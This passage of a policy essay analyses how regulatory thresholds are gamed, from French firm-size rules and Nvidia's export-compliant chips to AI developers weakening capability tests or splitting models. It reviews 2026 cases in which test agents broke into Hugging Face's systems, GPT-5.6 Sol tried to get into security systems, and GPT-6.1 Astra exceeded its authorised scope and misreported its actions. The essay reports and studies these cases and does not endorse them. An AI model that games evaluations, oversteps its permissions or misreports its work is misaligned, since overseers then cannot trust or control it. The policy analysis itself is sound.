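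The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve as firm size increases. Garicano and colleagues used that curve to represent France without its 50-employee laws, and inferred the cost of the laws from how the actual figures departed from it. There were more firms than the curve predicted with about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer with 50 to 58. Beyond that, the curve resumed at a lower level, which suggested that the laws were also holding back larger firms. The overall pattern matched a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. A firm's costs jumped by only about a fifth of one average wage at the fiftieth worker, so a fairly small penalty seems to have been enough to produce a visible cluster.

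Firms also tended to stay in the cluster. About 12 per cent of firms remained at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. Firms just below the line were unusually productive for their size, as expected if some could have grown but chose not to. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

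Those figures hold only if firms actually stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted employees from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms had hired their fiftieth worker and left someone off the tax form. The share of firms that under-reported their size rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, bringing the declared total to 49.

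Reporting a false headcount seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* workforce passed 49. The legal headcount was hard to calculate and not public, so unions and employees apparently relied on the figure the employer had published.

Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and doubted that it explained much. France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees, and lying could bring heavy fines. Investment and hours per worker also rose just below the threshold, as would be expected if firms were really getting more out of fewer people. Both accounts could be partly right, but the payroll evidence is a good reason to distrust the larger estimates of economic harm.

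A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a compute threshold will probably end up with a less capable one, which gives the public some of the protection it wanted, but training the same model and reporting a smaller number gives the public none. The European Commission's 30 per cent margin leaves some room for such underreporting. A developer that had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could choose an estimation method that gave 9 × 10^24 and still be within the margin.

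### Chips built to fit under a limit

The closest case in AI policy concerns chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted chip sales to China. Exporters needed a licence only if a chip exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data.

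Nvidia soon offered its Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially the banned A100 with slower connections (AI Business, *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*). An Nvidia spokesperson said it met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. As the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) explained, Nvidia and other companies had reduced the interconnect bandwidth of their chips for China without changing their peak processing performance.

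All this was legal because the rule covered only chips that met both limits. A company needed to lower only one number, and it chose the one its customers would miss least. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that the new chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on H800s, which suggests that BIS was right.

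In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and introduced "performance density", a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. Exporters now needed a regular licence for a data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density test would capture the A800 and H800.

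The density test also makes it harder to replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie says the change was meant to counter. Suppose a chip scores 6,000 and measures 800 square millimetres, for a density of 7.5. If the designer divides it into three equal chips, each scores only 2,000 but still has a density of 7.5, so each needs a licence. Four chips scoring 1,500 each wouldn't need one, though the customer would have to connect more of them. Putting all four on one circuit board would trigger the licence requirement again, because exporters must calculate the score for the whole board.

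Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which complied with the Biden administration's rules (Fortune, 2025). Its published specifications give it a score of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls began for chips of its density. But the H20 had plenty of memory bandwidth, which is especially useful for running a model after training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials thus returned to a measure they had abandoned eighteen months earlier.

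In its 2023 rule, BIS acknowledged that fixed parameters may need re-evaluation over time (BIS, 2023). It also explained that it had not given companies six months' notice of the original limits because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts. Advance notice of a threshold for AI models could similarly lead developers to hurry a model's release before the duties began.

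### Gaming a release rule

Release rules are probably easier to game than chip controls, because the developer usually takes the measurements itself. To stay under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 and recover the lost performance with more run-time compute or data from a larger model. This example is hypothetical, and a real case would be hard to prove because developers do the same things to save money.

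A developer could also divide the work among several models. In a hypothetical case, it trains ten specialists in subjects such as biology and programming, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and adds a small program that sends every question to the right one. Customers would see a single product that had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but no model in it would have crossed the European threshold. Decentralised training is different because it hides where the computing happened but produces only one model. Garicano and colleagues looked for the corporate equivalent in France, where an owner might run two firms of 25 people instead of one of 50. Independent firms showed the same cluster below 50, so splitting can't have been the main cause. But the drop at 50 was less pronounced when they combined subsidiaries into groups, which suggests that some owners had split their companies. California prevents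 this for its revenue limit by including the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Developers can keep a model below a capability threshold by testing it weakly. If the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate, a model exactly at that level has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten attempts. A developer that ran four slightly different versions of the test would have about a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one result that low, and could publish only that one without falsifying anything. Developers can also give the model too little time or too few tools. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score may be misleading even if the testers did their best. Outsiders therefore find it hard to distinguish a deliberately weak test from an honest failure to find a capability.

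The easiest way to game a threshold is to give the model or release a name that the rule doesn't cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental, although the public was already using the model.

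OpenAI faced a similar accusation the next month, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on safety testing. The accusation is accurate. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, later argued that the model was no more intelligent than the company's existing o3. That is a reasonable argument for a shorter report. No law required a system card at the time. But OpenAI was deciding for itself which models counted as "frontier", and a company with that power can exempt almost any model except its best.

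### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability but gave selected organisations access. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that this early access should have triggered a duty in version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis.

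Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. It also said that day that launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use the model to find security flaws, and that it had given access to more than 40 other organisations. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The LessWrong post argues that if giving access to the 40 organisations was a public deployment, so was giving it to the launch partners. Much of the internet depends on the partners' software, so a misaligned model could have done a lot of damage there.

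The replies came from other readers, not from Anthropic. One thought "public deployment" naturally meant that members of the general public could use the model, which they still could not do after the announcement. Another pointed out that Anthropic had cited the duty in its system card when explaining why it was publishing the discussion, as if the April release had triggered the duty. The first reader had already suggested that this passage might be left over from an earlier plan to release the model to everyone. Another objection was that, under the first reader's interpretation, the policy has duties for internal models and for generally available ones, but none for a model that only selected outsiders can use.

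Anthropic published its discussion before it had to if "public" means the general public, but several weeks late if it means anyone outside the company. The policy did not define the term, so the charge of a violation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic probably didn't limit access to avoid this duty, because writing the discussion was a small burden compared with keeping the model off the market. But a developer with a more burdensome duty could use the same gap on purpose. A drafter could close the gap by starting the duty when anyone outside the company first gets access, perhaps allowing a confidential report to the regulator instead if publication would reveal an unpatched security flaw.

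### Thresholds that change just before a release

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also move them. Critics accused Anthropic of doing something like this in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. The timing supports the accusation, since the change took effect on 14 May and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, on 22 May. The change also made the standard weaker. But Anthropic had changed the required level of security, not the capability that triggered it. Its reason, that insiders were a less likely source of a biological attack than ordinary users, does not depend on the timing. No public evidence shows that the company would have failed the old standard, though it would have been unlikely to publish such evidence.

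Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which ended its unconditional promise on safeguards, took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic first deployed Mythos internally on the same day, another coincidence that has attracted less attention. A rewrite on that scale presumably took months, so the model's arrival probably didn't prompt it at the last minute. But a company usually knows months in advance that it is training an unusually capable model.

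A threshold revision that comes shortly before a release is weaker evidence of gaming than it seems, because staff tend to examine a threshold closely only when a model is approaching it, and that is when they are most likely to notice real mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of honest revisions come shortly before a release, compared with 80 per cent of self-serving ones. Someone who first put the chance that a revision was self-serving at one in five should raise it to one in three on learning that it came just before a release, which is enough to justify asking questions but not to conclude that the revision was self-serving.

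An honest revision is more likely to rest on research that outsiders can check, and to tighten some requirements while loosening others, as Anthropic's 2024 revision did to some extent. A revision deserves more suspicion if it only loosens the rules and the company explains it only after somebody notices. Economists could detect avoidance in France without proving any one owner's motive because they had hundreds of thousands of firms to compare. Nobody can do the same for AI because there are perhaps only a few dozen frontier models.

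A rule could avoid the question of motive by requiring a developer to apply the old threshold to any model whose training began before the revision, unless the new threshold is stricter or an outside body approves an exception. Some models would then have to meet an outdated requirement, but only for one generation.

### Gaming an open-ended clause

Developers can game open-ended clauses by interpreting them in their own favor. Anthropic's policy included a second duty that could have applied to Mythos. If the company determined that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", it had 30 days to publish a discussion. Anthropic eventually judged the risk from a misaligned Mythos to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk does not qualify if "significant" describes the total risk, but it could qualify if the word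 describes the increase over public models. Even then, people could disagree about how large an increase is significant.

The 30 days also began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for that, so a developer could postpone the duty indefinitely by not deciding. On 2 April, Anthropic changed the comparison from public models to models covered by an earlier risk report. The LessWrong post calls this change irrelevant to Mythos, since the 30 days would already have run out if they had begun when the company first deployed the model. It calls the alleged breach of this duty doubtful and describes the case on partner access as stronger.

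A self-serving interpretation is harder to expose than a false number. Investigators can check a declared compute total against a cloud company's records, but they cannot use records to determine what "significant" means. The people interpreting the word may also be sincere, since staff who have spent a year on a model and expect to profit from its release will tend to find the arguments for releasing it convincing.

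Companies can also lobby the officials who apply an open-ended clause. In July 2025, three months after the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Nvidia then announced that the government would grant licences. The meeting may not have been decisive, because officials also argued that China would otherwise develop its own chips. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales, an arrangement that had little to do with whether the chips were dangerous.

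Companies lobby over fixed thresholds too, as the French and German pressure to raise the EU's compute threshold shows. But if they get a published number changed, the new number is public and applies to their competitors as well, whereas a favourable interpretation of an open-ended clause may exist only in a private letter to one company.

### Remedies

Using several measures makes a rule harder to avoid if exceeding any one of them triggers it. The 2022 chip limits failed because a company could escape them by reducing either measure, and laws that require both high compute and high revenue have the same weakness. If a rule covered any model with high compute, high test scores or many users, a developer would have to keep all three down to avoid it. However, the rule would also cover more harmless models. BIS had this problem when it lowered its performance threshold, and had to treat chips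 for video games differently from those "designed or marketed" for data centres. Companies could exploit that exception by changing how they market their chips, so BIS also looks at the chips' features.

Graduated duties make it less profitable to stop just below the line. In the example at the start of this section, crossing 10^25 FLOP cost $5 million at once. Suppose the cost instead started at zero and rose by $500,000 for each extra 10^24 FLOP. Since that much extra computing adds $1 million in profit, the developer would have no reason to stop at the line. The 2023 chip rules included a similar intermediate step. Exporters had to notify the government before sending certain chips just below the main threshold to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor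 Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). For AI models, reporting duties could begin well below the threshold for expensive safeguards. A ban is harder to phase in, but a regulator could allow fewer people access as the evidence of danger grows.

An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard an arrangement that artificially keeps a company outside a rule. Some of these clauses are specific. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. The 2023 chip rules extended licensing to foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China. According to CSET, they also required chip manufacturers to investigate further if a customer's design had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A release rule could similarly add up the compute of all the models in one product, count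 a preview as a release, and require cloud companies to investigate customers who split a very large training job among several accounts.

Specific clauses cover only the tricks that drafters expect, so tax laws often add a general one. Britain's general anti-abuse rule applies to tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. Such a clause is itself open-ended and would be awkward to apply to a case like the A800. Nvidia designed the chip to comply, which is what officials generally want companies to do. If every product designed to meet a limit counted as avoidance, the limit would be useless as a guide. A better test is whether the company reduced the danger by about as much as it reduced the measurement. A developer that trained a weaker model would pass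 this test, but one that divided an equally capable model into ten parts would fail.

Outside testing would reduce the reliance on developers to measure their own models. In the French research, the spike at 49 appeared in figures that employers supplied and disappeared when researchers used payroll records. Independent records of computing use could provide a similar check on developers' figures for training compute. To measure capabilities, outside testers would need to choose their own tests, have enough time and access to draw out what the model can do, and publish the results without the developer's approval. The developer could still give them an earlier or weaker version, so they should also be able to check that the model they tested is the one released.

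## What decided the contested releases of 2026

Five disputes in 2026 tested these rules, and a listed threshold clearly shaped the outcome of only one, the release of GPT-6 Astra. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. In June, a US government order led it to withdraw two newer models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, then cancelled the release of its successor.

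### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried that the model might damage Anthropic's own systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, but later tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work.

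Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company concluded that the model's risk was low or very low for every danger the policy lists. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It was least sure about automated research. It judged that the model had not compressed two years of progress into one, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

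A footnote states that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy alone, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone.

One reading is that the policy failed. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, yet its policy for managing catastrophic risk played no part in keeping the model off the market. Adding a cyber threshold alone might not have changed this, since Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover only models that can automate research. Its earlier unconditional promise on safeguards could arguably have covered a model this good at hacking, but Anthropic dropped that promise six weeks before announcing the model.

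The other reading is that Anthropic never meant the policy to cover this risk. The company reserves its list of thresholds for the most extreme harms, and it can have good reasons to withhold a model over much less severe ones. Doing so does not show that the policy failed.

This second reading explains the footnote better, but it doesn't justify leaving hacking off the list. The danger had been foreseen, since OpenAI already had a cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in February the company deployed the first model it treated as High in that category. OpenAI's list would probably have required strong safeguards before any release of a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI could then have offered the model widely once the safeguards were ready, as Anthropic did a few months later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Anthropic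 released a safer version of Mythos in June, which one of its executives called "deliberately more conservative".

A longer closed list could therefore have delayed Mythos Preview, though it might not have led to the same arrangement with partners. The public was fortunate that Anthropic chose to do more than its policy required, since nobody outside the company could have used the policy to demand that it do so.

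### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

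Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to make sure it complied with the order, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The order did not require it to cut off Americans, but presumably the company couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

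The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department send a company a private "is informed" notice, as it had done to restrict Nvidia's chip sales.

Anthropic gave the only detailed public account of the reason for the order. It said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Just Security describes the power to send notices as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Finding software flaws doesn't obviously belong in that category, so either the government had another concern or it relied on a different power. Outsiders can't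 tell which without seeing the order.

No listed export threshold seems to have applied, since Just Security reports that the two models had faced no export restrictions before. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, defined partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. Even that rule covered only copies of the weights and wouldn't have stopped foreign customers from using a model over the internet, so a closed list of thresholds alone would have left both models on sale.

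Critics objected most to the order's breadth and secrecy. Just Security called its breadth unprecedented and noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a connection to the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it. If so, a general rule would have covered those models too, or officials would have had to explain why it didn't. Publishing the evidence would have helped the government's case if Anthropic's claim was false, but might also have helped hackers.

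The order was also badly matched to its reported purpose. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, so excluding foreigners would have removed only part of the danger. Anthropic removed the rest by cutting off everyone.

Still, the government acted within a day, which no legislature could have done. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials apparently believed, a temporary halt while they investigated was defensible. The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted them and that the company would start restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

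The proposed FRONTIER Act might not have given Anthropic a hearing much sooner, because an 18-day halt under the Act could end before anyone heard the developer's objections. The main improvement would be that the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Just Security points out that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may have no option except private orders to individual companies. That criticism applies to Congress and the White House as much as to the officials who wrote the order.

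### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach happened during a hacking test called ExploitGym and did not involve a release. OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. The agents broke through OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and passwords or keys leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

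OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force and listed cybersecurity as a danger. But the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until September, so the requirement did not apply to the agents in July. OpenAI needed to make the requirement apply earlier, for example by requiring secure test environments for every model at the High level, and adding more dangers to the list would not have done that.

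OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible, because testers often turn safeguards off to find out everything a model can do. In a later simulation based on the incident, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks without those safeguards. In 56 per cent of tests, Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task.

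Capability thresholds create a risk of their own because developers have to run hacking tests to find out whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. The most informative tests give a capable model the tools and freedom to attack something. A rule that required more of these tests without requiring secure places to run them could make a breach more likely.

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored a more limited system and reviewed tasks individually. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

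The pause was mostly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes, the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Only the second involved a listed threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's insistence a few days earlier that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic might have been right about its own systems, but a competitor's employees or customers had no common test for comparing the two companies.

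After the breach, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory, which turned part of this judgement into a rule. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This trigger is precise without requiring anyone to predict what the model will do, and it would have been far more useful in July than naming another danger.

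California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can deal with conduct that a company's own thresholds missed, but this one came four months after the breach.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a listed threshold working. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit, unaided, unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

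Astra scored 100 per cent when OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

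Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded from all these results that Astra was Critical. That seems right, though someone still had to decide that the results amounted to "many" critical systems.

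OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause the severe harm that the threshold required the company to guard against. A criminal could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised action on its own. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders later.

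The threshold did not determine how much safety was enough for release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to get prohibited cyber help from it, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but at that rate someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that detect misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so the real chance is probably much lower. Another company could have seen the same figures and held the model back for another month.

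OpenAI made this decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The federal government had a framework for reviewing models, but Axios reported in August that the framework did not define what counted as a state-of-the-art model or a sufficient national risk.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might have to approve a flagged action before continuing, while software that uses the model directly would have its task stopped.

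A closed list alone would probably have produced the delay and some stronger protection. It would not necessarily have limited the cyber tools to a few testers, because OpenAI could have tried to meet the same requirement another way. The threshold was still valuable to outsiders because they knew in August what a Critical rating would require and could ask in September whether OpenAI had done it.

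### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to give up on a task but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

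These faults are related to the improvement, because a model that gets past every obstacle, instead of lazily stopping at each one, will sometimes get past a security control. Jain acknowledged that the right balance was hard to find.

OpenAI's public reasons don't show that a listed threshold required the cancellation. In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI said it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Neither that explanation nor Jain's mentions a capability level. The company's Frontier Governance Framework includes loss of control among its risks, which could cover a model that exceeds its authority. But a named risk requires an assessment, and OpenAI did not cite a result under that framework as its reason.

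The existing cyber threshold might have required the decision indirectly. GPT-6.1 Astra was an updated version of a Critical model, so it was probably Critical too. OpenAI had already said that safeguards for a Critical model must protect against unauthorised actions by the model itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its scope made those safeguards inadequate, the framework would have barred its release. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI could have responded by adding more monitoring and releasing the model anyway.

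OpenAI rated the original Astra Critical and released it. If its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had the same rating, the rating can't explain why OpenAI cancelled the second release. The difference was in how the models behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was what it tended to do, which capability thresholds don't measure because they cover only what a model can do.

A developer could also set a threshold for behaviour, such as promising not to release a model that exceeds its authority more often than its predecessor did in the same test. That rule would probably have prevented the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, a developer that released one badly behaved model would set itself a low standard for the next. It would also have to keep the test out of its models' training.

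Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks the cancellation was probably right and credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously, but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. The objection applies to the release of Astra too. A list of thresholds doesn't make a company independent of its commercial interests, though it can help other people notice when the company has put those interests first.

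OpenAI has since called for more listed thresholds. In an essay published on 30 November, it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

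Perplexity would be a useful way to choose models for scrutiny because it reflects general ability and doesn't require anyone to name a danger. But it might not have distinguished GPT-6.1 Astra from Astra, because later training can make a model more or less likely to exceed its instructions without making it much better at predicting text. The monitoring requirement would have been more relevant, particularly since GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its own actions accurately, but somebody would have to decide how much monitoring was enough.

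OpenAI also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and that its September pause in training set it back against competitors. This is a good argument for shared thresholds, but a company that wanted its competitors to slow down would also make it.

### What five cases can establish

| Case | Main rule or power | Did a listed threshold apply? | Who decided | Would a closed list alone have had the same result? |
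|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No, because the list had no cyber threshold | Anthropic | No, though a list with a cyber threshold might have delayed it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US export controls | Apparently not | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic cut off everyone | No |
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cyber was listed, but safeguards during development applied only at Critical | OpenAI, after the breach | No |
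| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, Critical for cyber | OpenAI | Mostly, but OpenAI chose the limits on access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its own safety standards | OpenAI gave none as its reason | OpenAI | Probably not |

The last column is the least certain, because it depends on what companies would have done under rules they didn't have. The reasons also come mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic may have been glad to limit demand for a model that was expensive to run, and OpenAI may have worried that customers would dislike an agent that ignored instructions. Either motive could have helped decide a close case without making the stated safety concern false.

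The sample is biased as well as small. People rarely argue about a release when a threshold has settled it, so disputes tend to involve the cases that lists handle badly. Suppose developers considered 30 releases in a year, and lists settled 20 of the 25 that nobody disputed but only one of the five that became controversial. Someone who looked only at the controversies would conclude that lists settle 20 per cent of releases, when the true share was 70 per cent. Companies may also have quietly abandoned models because they crossed a threshold, and those would never appear in the news.

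Even so, the cases show how lists can fail. None of the five involved a danger that nobody had imagined. Only one of the four failures can be attributed to a missing danger, hacking, which another developer had already listed. In the other three, the list took effect too late, had no threshold for a model's behaviour, or was absent from the relevant part of the law.

Better evidence would have to come from people outside the companies. Independent evaluators investigated the Hugging Face breach only after it happened. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from inside. ITPro reports that they can get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

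Some researchers think this is too little. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

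The restrictions matter because a release decision often depends on an argument between colleagues that the final report leaves out. An assessor who sees only the test results can check whether a model crossed a threshold, but will find it harder to learn why the company stopped one model and released another. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to review a release decision. Transluce's comes closest because Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, the kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

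## Whether a closed list can be enough

The argument that a closed list can't govern the most dangerous models has four premises:

1. Nobody will foresee some of the gravest dangers.
2. A closed list does not cover a danger it does not name.
3. Lawmakers and developers cannot update a list in time.
4. Someone with the power to act on an unlisted danger will recognise it and act.

If nobody can foresee, list or add every danger in time, some dangerous models will get past any closed list. An open-ended clause would stop them only if someone recognised the danger and acted. That someone would do so is the hardest of the four premises to support.

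### Unforeseen dangers

Events in 2026 are some evidence against the claim that the gravest dangers will be unforeseen. Most of what alarmed people that year was hacking or loss of control, both of which legislators and developers had named long before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still warns that frontier systems may create major risks that are hard to anticipate fully. It points out that the frontier moves both when developers train better models and when they give models new tools and permissions.

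One year without a wholly new kind of danger is weak evidence that a closed list is enough. If such a danger appeared once every five years on average, about four years in five would still pass without one. People also tend to find the dangers they test for, so they could miss a new kind.

A danger can belong to a familiar category and still take a form that the thresholds don't measure. For example, a threshold that applies to one model at a time can miss what a group of models can do. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and warned that several models together might cause a catastrophe, or that a model might contribute to one indirectly, through a long chain of causes. Two years later, ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate about a summer of "multi-agent AI incidents".

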